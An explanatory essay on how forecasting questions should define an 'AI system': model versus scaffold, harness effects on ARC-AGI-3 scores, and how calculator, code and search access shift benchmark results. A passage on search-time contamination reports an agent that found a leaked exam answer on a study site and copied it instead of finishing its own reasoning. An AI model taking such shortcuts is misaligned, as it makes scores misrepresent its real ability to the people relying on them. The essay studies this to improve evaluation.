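# What counts as an "AI system" in a forecast: autonomy, tools and current language models

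## Why a forecast about AI needs a definition of "AI system"

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often take the form "an AI system will do X by 2030". Policymakers consult such forecasts, which come from expert surveys and public online platforms, to judge how fast the technology will move. These forecasts need to define "AI system" as well as X, which might be passing an exam or proving a theorem. An "AI system" could be a trained language model by itself, the same model with a search engine and a calculator, or a commercial product whose users correct its mistakes as they go. A model that can do X in 2030 with tools and a helpful user may not be able to do it alone until years later.

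### How a forecasting question resolves

A forecasting question is about a future event and is written so that someone can later answer it and score the forecasts. Metaculus, an online platform that collects, combines and scores thousands of people's forecasts, gives the usual forms: "Will X happen by a certain date?", "When will X happen?" and "What will the value of X be?" Each question has resolution criteria, the written rules for what evidence settles it and how. The person, panel or platform that applies those rules is the resolver. Metaculus likens the criteria to a legal contract because participants accept the scoring method in advance.

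A common score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is q expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. This is guaranteed only if the forecaster and the resolver have the same event in mind.

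Suppose Ana and Ben agree on every fact about AI and are asked, "Will an AI system translate a novel to a publishable standard before 2030?" Both put the chance at 80% if a human translator may correct the draft, and at 30% if nobody may. Ana assumes corrections are allowed and answers 80%, while Ben assumes they aren't and answers 30%. An onlooker might mistake the 50-point gap for a dispute about the future of AI, but they disagree only about whether a system that needs human corrections counts. If by 2030 corrected translations meet the standard and uncorredcted ones don't, a resolver who shares Ben's reading will give him a Brier score of 0.09 and Ana 0.64, where lower is better. Averaging their forecasts doesn't help, because the result, 55%, isn't their estimate under either reading.

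A forecaster who notices the ambiguity has to predict how the resolver will interpret the question as well as how good translation software will be. If she thinks the resolver will allow corrections with probability w, her best answer is 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w).

Metaculus describes the same failure. When two diligent readers reasonably understand a question in different ways, one of them will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own, and the forecasts carry little information. In bad cases the platform annuls the question and scores nobody. To prevent this, Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* urge question writers to define their terms without worrying about pedantry, and recommend a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock. The test is whether a genuine clairvoyant, given the question, could look into the future and say definitively whether the event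 happened. One of the guidelines' examples of a question that does poorly on this test is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply. Ana and Ben's question has the same problem, because a clairvoyant who saw a model draft the novel in 2029 and an editor repair forty sentences still couldn't answer it.

Forecasters can have this trouble even with their own predictions. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog, recounts how its writer went back to score her January predictions about AI before the year was over, only months after she had written them. One was that AIs would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After a run of news about AI-proved theorems, she decided that this prediction had clearly failed, but then found the matter more ambiguous than she had assumed.

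### The question about AI in schools

The best-documented case comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute that collects forecasts about AI from experts, people with outstanding forecasting records ("superforecasters") and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three rounds, which included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The respondents were careful, with the median expert spending 44 minutes on each survey of five or six questions. Each question came with background, past data where any existed, and resolution criteria. According to the paper, the criteria are meant to leave forecasters little room for different interpretations and to make it possible to check accuracy later.

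In the third round, the institute asked what percentage of weekly instructional hours American schoolchildren would spend, on average, using AI-powered tutoring or teaching tools at the end of 2027 and of 2030. No official figure existed for current use, so the background material gave related ones. A 2024 report found that 75% of pupils worldwide had used AI at some point, and a survey that year found that 49% of American pupils used ChatGPT for school-related work at least weekly. The material also gave the length of the school week as about 28 hours. The institute planned to settle the question with official statistics or, if there were none, with the panel's own estimate at the time.

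Murphy and colleagues excluded the question from their analysis because forecasters had adopted "opposing interpretations" of it. Their explanatory note doesn't describe these interpretations, but the question's wording allows several. Suppose a forecaster expects that in 2030 the average pupil will spend one hour of a 28-hour school week with a dedicated AI tutor and four more with a general chatbot, and that 90% of pupils will use one or the other. Three different answers would fit that expectation. If only dedicated tutors count, the answer is 1/28, or about 4%. If chatbots count as well, it is 5/28, or about 18%. A forecaster who followed the background figures, which are shares of pupils rather than hours, might enter 90%.

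The case shows that people can misread a question even when it has a plan for resolution. Falling back on the panel's own estimate would have produced a number to score forecasters against, but many of them had meant to forecast something else. The phrase "AI system" does not appear in the question, so the case doesn't show that this phrase in particular misleads people.

Subtler misreadings may remain in the questions that the institute kept. Where forecasters had given a range, Murphy and colleagues split the total variance of the forecasts into the average uncertainty within each person's forecast and the spread between people's central estimates. The spread between people made up 51% of the total. Differences in how people read a question add to this spread, and the calculation can't separate them from differences of opinion about AI. Nobody knows how much of the 51% they explain.

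LEAP had an existing definition of autonomy to use for its question about the share of American ride-hailing trips taken in driverless cars. Panelists counted only vehicles at Level 4 or above on the SAE scale, an engineering standard. A Level 4 car needs no human intervention while its automated driving is on, though the automated driving may work only in limited conditions. There is no equally established scale for questions about AI in general.

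### Model, tool, scaffold, agent

Part of the difficulty is that "AI" can refer to several arrangements of the same technology. A routine office task is enough to show how they differ.

Suppose a spreadsheet lists 200 invoices, each with a quantity, a unit price and an empty cell for the total. A person types the first row, 48,317 units at $29.64 each, into a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model is a trained network that turns an input into an output, and an LLM does this by producing text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. The LLM might answer $1,432,095.88, which looks right but is $20 too low.

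Now the person connects a calculator as a tool, which is a program outside the model that the model can call. The model writes out the multiplication in an agreed format. Ordinary software recognises the format, runs the calculator and adds the result to the model's input, and the model replies with $1,432,115.88. The network has not changed, so whether "the AI" can now multiply depends on whether the calculator counts as part of it.

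There are 199 rows left. Software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, can run the model in a loop. It gives the model a row, passes back the calculator's result, writes the total into the file and records which rows are finished, until none remains. In the simplest version, a programmer has fixed every step in advance. In a more flexible one, the model receives the whole file, several tools and an instruction to complete the file, and its own outputs determine what happens next. For example, it might open the file, find no price in row 57, search the price list, fill the gap and carry on. A model in a scaffold is called an agent when it chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal in this way.

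### The working definition and its four parts

Nicholas Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, needed a definition broad enough for all of these. Carlini, a computer scientist, was frustrated by confident claims that nothing could refute, such as "AIs can never reason", and invited readers to answer about 30 questions with numbers instead. Half the questions called for a probability, and the rest for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. His example of a refutable claim was that an AI system will never beat a human at Go. That claim specifies the task but not what counts as an AI system, so he defined "AI System" in a side note as a hypothetical system that can do anything it wants "as long as it doesn't receive human input". The definition included the LLMs of the day, as well as LLMs that could also use the internet, run programs, use a calculator,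 or write code and evaluate it.

An AI system is a system that acts without human input and is allowed to use the internet, run code and use a calculator. This working definition has four parts: the boundary of the system, its tools, the absence of human input and the standard of success. Carlini's note roughly covers the first three and leaves the standard of success to each question.

The boundary separates the system from everything else, and Carlini's wording puts both a bare LLM and the whole spreadsheet agent inside it. Other question writers are less explicit. One Metaculus title is about the first "AI model" to exceed an IQ of 130 on a test outside its training data, and another is about whether "any AI system" will beat a team of professional forecasters in a tournament before 2030. Forecasters presumably pictured a bare model taking the IQ test and a system with access to the news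 entering the tournament, since it would struggle without that access, but the titles don't specify either.

LEAP is similarly inconsistent within a single question, about the gap between the best "open-weight" AI models, whose trained networks anyone can download, and the best closed ones. For FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the table of current scores that Murphy and colleagues gave panelists lists only models, with 24.8% for GPT-5 and 2.1% for Kimi K2. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, it lists a scaffold and a model together, with 70.8% for Moatless Tools with Claude 4 Sonnet and 65.4% for OpenHands with Kimi K2. The scaffolds differ, so some of the 5.4-point gap may come from them rather than from the models.

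Tools are optional under the working definition, and the three in the rule are only examples, since Carlini's list ends in "etc." He forbids only human input, but the four words he uses to do so can be read in several ways. Suppose the person at the desk tells the spreadsheet agent that it misread the currency in row 112, and the agent then gets the totals right. On a strict reading, no AI system produced those totals. An even stricter reading might count the original instruction as forbidden human input too.

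The last thing to define is success. If the agent fills in 199 totals correctly and gets one wrong, somebody has to decide whether it has done the job. Carlini's questions set their own standards for success. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) reports readers' answers to one that asked what share of the other participants in a well-known programming contest the "best off-the-shelf AI system" would outscore. Their ranges were so narrow and so scattered that at most half could be right, whatever happened. Carlini attributes this to overconfidence, and anyone could indeed have entered 0 to 100. But some of the scatter may come from the words "off-the-shelf", which could mean a plain chatbot or a coding agent that tests its own programs.

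In its question on general AI progress, LEAP set one standard for many tasks by counting a capability as existing when some AI system can do the task about as reliably as a human professional, and for no more than that professional's pay. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, builds the standard into its unit of measurement, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that LEAP panelists have forecast this measure too. Anyone citing a time horizon has to give the success rate, because a model that completes two-hour tasks half the time will complete only shorter ones four times out of five.

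## Where the system begins and ends: model, scaffold and several models together

Writers of forecasting questions use "AI model" and "AI system" loosely, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found that many other sources also blur the distinction. The paper gathered definitions from more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and from 37 academic works selected from 896. It counted 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term and 43 of an AI model. The paper focuses on law, where the distinction matters because the European Union's AI Act puts some duties on providers of models and others on providers of systems, so a company has to know which it is selling. Forecasters need the same distinction to know what has to do X.

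ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, defines an AI system as a kind of "engineered system" and a model as a physical, mathematical or other logical representation of something, such as a process or a body of data. It also describes the system as containing a model and using it to produce predictions. In a weather service, for example, the model represents the atmosphere, and the surrounding software uses the model to predict rain.

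An LLM doesn't fit well if a model is something that represents something else and supplies predictions to a separate decision-making part. After its first round of training, an LLM does represent the text it learned from. Companies then train it further to be a helpful assistant, which makes it represent that text less accurately (it produces less offensive language, for example), but nobody regards it as less of a model. An LLM inside an agent also makes the decisions itself, rather than only supplying predictions.

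Sun and colleagues trace most official definitions to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The OECD first used "model" to mean a representation of the environment, but came to use it for almost any function from inputs to outputs. Companies' labels have changed too. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has published "system cards" since GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers the product's safety filters.

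### Trained parameters and everything else

Sun and colleagues propose definitions of "model" and "system" for today's neural networks. A model consists of its trained parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and its architecture, which specifies exactly how those numbers turn an input into an output. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these with any other components.

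Something is part of the model if it is a component of the system and is made of trained parameters. The user's prompt doesn't meet this test, and neither does the temperature setting, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each piece of text. A database that the software searches for relevant documents may be part of the system, but it isn't part of the model because it holds data rather than parameters. A LoRA adapter, which is a small set of extra trained parameters attached to an existing network to change its behaviour, is part of the model. The architecture is an exception to the test, and counts as part of the model even though it isn't made of trained parameters, because the parameters can't compute anything without it.

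Some networks route each input to a few of many internal "experts". Sun and colleagues count such a network as one model, because the experts and the router produce a single result together and were not designed to work separately. They are less consistent about the filters that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. A filter made of hand-written rules is clearly outside the model. Their summary table counts a trained filter as part of the model "in some cases", but they later class output filters as parts of the system and not of the model. Their reasoning about experts suggests that a trained filter is a second model inside the same system if it can judge a text by itself.

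### From a bare model to a team of agents

How much does this settle for a forecaster? The spreadsheet of 200 invoices can serve as a test again.

A bare model is a file of parameters with its architecture. Under the proposed definitions it is never a system by itself, because it has no interface. Sharkey and colleagues, whom Sun and colleagues cite as a contrast, allow that a model can also be a system, and Carlini's definition likewise counts an LLM alone as one. The disagreement matters little in practice. For a model to total an invoice, somebody has to pass it the row and read the answer, and whatever they use to do so is an interface. The "AI model" in the Metaculus title about IQ must therefore have an interface too.

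Suppose a programmer stores a fixed prompt, "check the currency before multiplying", which the software adds to every input. Sun and colleagues waver over whether a stored prompt is a component of the system or only an input to it, but either way it is outside the model. If the prompt raises accuracy from 90% to 99%, the system has improved even though the model is unchanged.

In September 2025, a Shanghai court used similar reasoning about blame when it convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's LLM. The developers argued that the LLM was inherently able to write sexually explicit text. The court looked instead at how they had changed the system prompt, configured the safety constraints and designed the app.

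An agent clearly counts as a system under the proposed definitions, but Sun and colleagues leave open whether its tools are part of that system. A calculator program installed alongside the agent looks like a component, while a public search engine looks more like part of the environment. The working definition allows tools both inside and outside the system, so for many questions the distinction matters only if the question restricts the system itself. For example, an agent on a laptop might pass the bar exam by sending the hard questions to a far larger model in a data centre. The answer to "Will an AI system that runs on one laptop pass the bar exam by 2030?" would then be yes if the larger model is a tool outside the system, but not if it is a component, because the system wouldn't run on one laptop.

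Finally, five agents might share the invoices, with one reading them, three computing totals and one checking. If all five run the same network, they use one model, but if they run different networks, there are several models, because each can work by itself, unlike the experts in a routed network. Counting systems is harder because Sun and colleagues allow a system to contain several models and smaller systems, so the team is a system and so is each member. The team therefore qualifies for a question about whether "an AI system" will do X. But the definition doesn't limit the team's size. Two companies' purchasing agents that negotiate by e-mail also have models, interfaces and something that connects them, and few people would call the pair one system.

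### "A single unified software system"

Two Metaculus questions about general AI, with median dates several years apart, add a condition to deal with this. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, wrote the easier one. It requires a "single unified software system" that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the program from a person, at the standard of a competition award called the Loebner Silver Prize;
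- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns a reader can only interpret with common sense;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The harder Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has the same phrase about a unified system but lists more demanding tasks. According to a copy with the same title on Manifold, another forecasting platform, it is enough that "at least some humans" can complete the tasks. The Turing test is adversarial, with judges instructed to probe, and lasts two hours. It allows images and audio as well as text. The list also includes answering questions across many fields, solving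 programming problems and assembling a model car from instructions.

Both questions explain "unified" by example. In the easier one, the system must be integrated enough to explain, for instance, how it reached an answer on the SAT, or to tell an observer what is on the screen and how far it has got in the game. The harder one gives equivalent examples for answering questions and assembling the car. A note in brackets says the main purpose is to rule out a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks" like those on the list, and to require "a single system applicable to many problems", rather than to test introspection. Four separate programs behind a menu, one for each task, would clearly fail this requirement.

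An LLM with a calculator should count as unified, because a calculator isn't specialised to any task on the list. The case is less clear if the LLM talks to the judges and does the mathematics itself, but hands the game to a network trained to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. The combination satisfies the examples, because the LLM can watch the screen and report progress. But the game network is a sub-system specialised to a listed task, which is what the note is meant to exclude. Since the note only rules out systems "simply" assembled from such parts, a resolver could defend either answer. Distinguishing models from systems doesn't settle the question, because the LLM and the game network are two models in one system whether or not that system counts as unified.

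Some readers of the easier question object that "unified" excludes too little. A company could train an existing LLM further on SAT mathematics, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The same parameters would then handle every task, and the network could explain its answers and describe the screen, but it might still be poor at everything else. The question limits the hours of play and allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. However, it permits other mathematics texts and doesn't rule out earlier practice on very similar games.

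Defenders of the wording reply that the tasks differ so much that any single network able to do them all would be general enough to do much more. They add that nobody seems to have built a network that does only those tasks. The first claim could be true, but the wording doesn't guarantee it, and training a network on one task can make it worse at dissimilar ones. The absence of such a narrow network so far shows only that companies have had little reason to build it. If a company did build one, the resolver could still reject it for not being "applicable to many problems", but would have to test it on problems the question doesn't list.

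### One model in two harnesses

Keeping the test problems secret makes it harder to train for them. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, built such a test and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test-taker plays unfamiliar puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells, without instructions or a stated goal. A system beats the benchmark if it needs no more moves than people do, on average, in games it has never seen. Thinking between moves doesn't count against it. In the foundation's trials people could solve every game, while the best AI systems of March 2026 scored below 1%.

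The foundation originally tested every model with the same system prompt and no custom harness. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who had built software for the test. The article also reports a trial with Duke University in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which it had a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

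In July, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the common harness was lowering models' scores. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again with only a record of past moves and short notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning between moves, and the other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, which anyone can play, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

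ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives the next OpenAI model a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, on games that aren't public. The Standard harness has the same minimal interface for every company's models, and lets a model carry forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's testing policy is to give models no additional tools, such as code execution or web search, without declaring them.

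The two best scores come from different reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize's full results allow a comparison at each setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

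The gap is about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly changes the score. ARC Prize reports a single run rather than an average, so differences of a point or two there mean little.

ARC Prize uses the Standard figure to compare companies, because every provider's model gets the same interface. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person can. It uses the Provider Adapter figure separately, to measure how well a model performs with the memory features its provider built for it.

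OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the higher score, 99.9%. It also quoted Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, as saying that Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels and had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. Both percentages come from the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

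Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch and admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made it too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. But the article's headline gives the harness too much credit. Sol had the same two memory features in OpenAI's July experiment and reached only 38.3%, so they don't bring every model close to 100%. The comparison is rough because the sets of games differed and OpenAI ran that experiment itself, but it suggests that Astra needed both the better model and the better harness to reach 99.9%.

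### Crediting the combination or the model

Should a forecast credit whatever combination of model and software works, or only what the model does in a scaffold that all models share?

OpenAI argues for the combination. It trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning and sells them with that feature on, so a harness that discards that reasoning tests a setup its customers don't use. This argument doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives, though the company does gain from higher scores. A shared scaffold isn't neutral, because a model trained to write good notes will presumably do better in the Standard harness than an equally capable one whose developer relied on hidden reasoning.

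However, a scaffold can itself contain the solution. The hand-crafted harness that took Opus 4.6 to 97.1% was no help on an unfamiliar game, so a forecaster who credited that score to "an AI system" would have learned little about what the model could do next. This objection applies much less to the Provider Adapter, because retained reasoning and compaction are general features for long conversations and contain no hints about the puzzles.

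A third Astra experiment falls between these cases. ARC Prize ran the model in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code, and the model built its own programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. These programs are specialised sub-systems, but Metaculus' "unified" requirement should probably allow them, because the general system made them during the test and no person assembled them in advance. ARC Prize still counts the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because its human testers had no code interpreter.

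Crediting the model and scaffold together suits forecasts about effects. An employer who wants to know whether software will take over invoice processing by 2030 will buy the model with its scaffold and doesn't care which part does the work. Crediting both also suits a security agency that wants to know when an AI system will be able to break into a power company's network, because an attacker will use the best scaffold available. A forecast based on a minimal scaffold would probably give too late a date.

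A shared scaffold suits forecasts that compare models or follow a trend. A trend line from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 99.9% would mix a change of model with a change of harness. Forecasts about general intelligence also need a scaffold that nobody prepared for the particular test. The Provider Adapter meets that condition, even though it differs between companies.

The choice of harness can decide how a question resolves. Suppose that in August 2026 a platform had asked, "Will an AI system score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 before October?" Astra's result with the Provider Adapter would resolve it as yes, but Astra falls 27 points short if only the Standard harness counts. The working definition favours yes, because it allows any scaffold that runs without human input. A question writer who wants the stricter test has to name the harness, which is now easy because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*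 distinguishes the two.

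## What internet, code and calculator access change

The two memory features in the Provider Adapter only helped Astra keep track of its own reasoning, but a tool can give a model information it lacks, such as the exact product of two numbers or this morning's news. The three tools in the working definition (internet, code and calculator access) make up for different weaknesses and distort tests in different ways.

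### The calculator

In the invoice example, the LLM without a calculator got 48,317 × $29.64 wrong by $20. An LLM writes a number from left to right, a few digits at a time. In long multiplication the carries run from right to left, so the leading digits depend on sums the model hasn't written down yet. It can write out the working first, but one mistake makes the total wrong. With a calculator, the model only has to set up the calculation.

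A model with a calculator still has to enter the right numbers. If it miscopies the quantity as 48,371, the calculator multiplies correctly and returns $1,433,716.44, but the total is wrong. An arithmetic test therefore becomes a test of whether the model sets up the calculation correctly. Calculator access would make a question such as "Will an AI system reliably multiply two 20-digit numbers by 2030?" pointless, because ordinary programs could do that decades ago. It hardly affects a question about invoices or tax returns, where it doesn't matter whether the model or the calculator does the multiplication.

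### Code

To use a code tool, the model writes a program as text. The scaffold runs it, usually on an isolated machine called a sandbox, and adds whatever the program prints to the model's input. If the output is an error message, the model can correct the program and try again. Running code makes up for a model's weakness at computations that are too long to write out step by step.

Suppose an exam asks how many whole numbers below a million have digits that add up to 20. A good student treats each number as six digits, adding leading zeros if necessary. There are 53,130 ways to split 20 among six places if a place can hold any amount. The student subtracts 18,018 for splits that put ten or more in some place, then adds back the 15 splits with ten in two places, which were subtracted twice. The answer is 35,127. A model with a code tool can get the same answer in about a second by writing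 a four-line program that checks all million numbers. It can therefore answer correctly without finding the counting argument, which is the skill the examiner wanted to test.

Code access can also give a system the other tools. Any program can do arithmetic, and if the machine has a network connection, a program can download web pages or send the problem to another model. A question that allows code but not the internet therefore has to specify an offline sandbox.

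### The internet

Internet access usually means that the model can search the web and open pages. To search, the model writes a query and receives a list of web addresses with short extracts. To open a page, it picks an address, and the scaffold fetches the page and returns the text or a summary. The model then decides whether to search again, open another page or answer.

Internet search supplies facts that are missing from training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as May 2026, so without search the model would have no information about June's news on the day of its release. Search also helps with older facts that a model never learned or can't reproduce reliably.

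The internet also contains exam answers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how often agents find them. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent whose logs show every search and page visit, on six sets of medical questions. In one case, the agent was partway through its reasoning when it opened a page on Chegg, a study-help site, that had the question and its answer. It then gave that answer instead of continuing its own reasoning.

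On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, the agent found explicit answers to nearly a quarter. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another set, MedQA.

These shares exaggerate the effect on scores, because an agent may find the answer to a question that it would have got right anyway. On MedQA, Tongyi DeepResearch scored 89.0% with search disabled and 91.3% with it enabled, so leaked answers can't have added much. The gain was larger on 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. The score rose from 15.4% to 24.8%, or 14 more correct answers. According to an automatic detector, the agent had found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions. The detector misses some leaks (it caught 83% on a set that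 people had checked), but most of the gain probably came from pages that helped without giving the answer away. Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%.

### One model, two scores on Humanity's Last Exam

Developers now often publish two HLE scores for a model, one with tools and one without. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview both ways in April 2026. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarises the test, gives its scores as 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* reproduces DeepSeek's own figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, which are 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them.

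| Model or agent | Questions | What the second run added | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 149 medical questions from HLE | Web search | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Grok 4 | HLE | Web access | 25.4% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | HLE | Tools not specified | 42.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | HLE | Web search, page visits, code and compaction | 56.8% | 64.7% |

The figures for Tongyi DeepResearch and Grok 4 come from Wang and colleagues.

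DeepSeek's model scores 14.1 points below Anthropic's Mythos Preview when neither has tools and 4.7 points below when both do. A chart that compared DeepSeek's 60.0% with tools to Mythos Preview's 56.8% without them would show DeepSeek 3.2 points ahead. No fixed correction converts a score without tools into a score with them, because tools added 17.3 points for DeepSeek's model and only 7.9 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had less room to improve, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because tools closed about 30% of the gap between DeepSeek's score and 100%, and about 18% of Mythos Preview's.

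The scores also measure different things, because a model without tools has to recall the relevant facts and reason from them, while a model with tools can do research. The result with tools depends partly on how long the tester lets the model continue. Anthropic allowed Mythos Preview up to three million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), with compaction every 50,000. Some of the 7.9 points may come from that allowance, and the published totals don't show how much came from search and how much from code. Even the 4.7-point gap with tools is a rough comparison, since DeepSeek doesn't describe its tools.

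To guard against leaked answers, Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss HLE from both searches and page visits, and had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, review every transcript. If a review confirmed that Mythos Preview had retrieved an answer from such a source, Anthropic counted the answer as wrong.

Whether a forecaster uses the score with tools or the one without can change how a question resolves. "Will an AI system score 60% on HLE by May 2026?" resolves as yes if Mythos Preview is allowed tools and as no if it isn't. The working definition permits tools, which supports resolving the question as yes.

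### Search in forecasting systems

Events that haven't happened yet are a cleaner test of search because nobody can have published the answer. Waiting for the outcome is slow, so researchers often give a system questions that have already resolved and try to hide everything published after the forecast date. To find out what search contributes, they run an ablation, repeating the test with that one component removed.

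*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents independently search for news about a question, and each gives a probability. A supervisor agent then runs more searches to resolve disagreements among them. Finally, a statistical correction pushes the result away from 50%, because LLMs tend to be too cautious. The researchers tested the effect of search without the supervisor or the correction. On ForecastBench, a public benchmark of forecasting questions, search improved the average Brier score slightly, from 0.1230 to 0.1140 (lower is better).

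Earlier studies had found no benefit from search. According to Alur and colleagues, ForecastBench got its best results from an LLM without search, and adding search made forecasts worse. Alur and colleagues plausibly attribute this partly to rigid search methods. When they had a model write three queries in advance, instead of choosing each one after reading the previous results, it scored 0.1217 with the weaker of their two search engines, barely better than with no search.

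They also argue that the earlier systems needed news less because they received prediction-market prices, which already reflect it. Their own figures give this little support. On questions taken from markets, the prices helped, but search helped almost as much with them as without them. It improved the score by 0.031 when the system had no prices (from 0.116 to 0.085) and by 0.028 when it did (from 0.103 to 0.075).

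It was difficult to keep the answers out of the search results. For a question on whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024, a harmless query such as "Google stock price analysis" could return an article that gave the outcome, even with a date limit, because websites update old pages. The researchers used an LLM judge to flag suspicious results. They checked 502 records by hand and found that the judge had flagged 16 leaks and missed nine. As a worst case, they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question that had at least five flags, and the Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. That check relies on the same imperfect judge, so their test on live markets is better evidence.

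In August 2025, the system answered questions from markets that were still open, with the main prediction-market sites blocked. On the 64 markets that closed within days, it scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without, where lower is better and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. A leak can't explain the gap. However, the sample is small, and markets that close so quickly probably depend on recent news more than most do, so the usual benefit of search is likely to be smaller.

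*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes BLF, a newer system that keeps a running summary of its beliefs. The agent starts with a probability of 50% and takes up to ten steps. At each step it revises the probability, lists the evidence for and against and any open questions, and then searches, opens a page, fetches data or submits its forecast. The system runs this process five times and combines the results.

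One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one attempt, the agent lowered its forecast to 5% after it found evidence that such renamings usually fail. It raised the forecast to 65% when it learned that the American president had ordered the change and that Google Maps had adopted the new name. After several more searches, it found that WorldAtlas used fixed map images, which the site might take years to replace. It submitted 28%, and WorldAtlas didn't make the change in time.

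Murphy reports scores on the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score. Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 50. Over 400 questions, BLF scored 69.4 with search and 64.9 without. Nearly all the benefit was on questions from prediction markets, where removing search lowered the index from 77.1 to 68.7, equivalent to raising the Brier score from about 0.052 to 0.098. On questions about data series such as share prices, search made no difference distinguishable from noise. Without search, the agent could still fetch the data directly, which presumably gave it most of the information it needed. Removing the data tools lowered the index by 2.8 on the series questions but raised it by 2.0 on the market questions.

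BLF had four protections against leaks. The search engine filtered results by date, an LLM removed any that revealed later events, the data tools stopped at the forecast date, and the system blocked the sites that would settle the questions. A later audit put the rate of undetected leakage at about 1.5%. Murphy also let the agent search up to the present, to estimate the best score that perfect information could give. Its index on market questions was then about 91, against 84.2 for a version that had the same market prices but no access to later information. The difference of about seven points is a rough measure of how much an unguarded test could inflate a forecasting system's score.

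### Do tools hide missing abilities?

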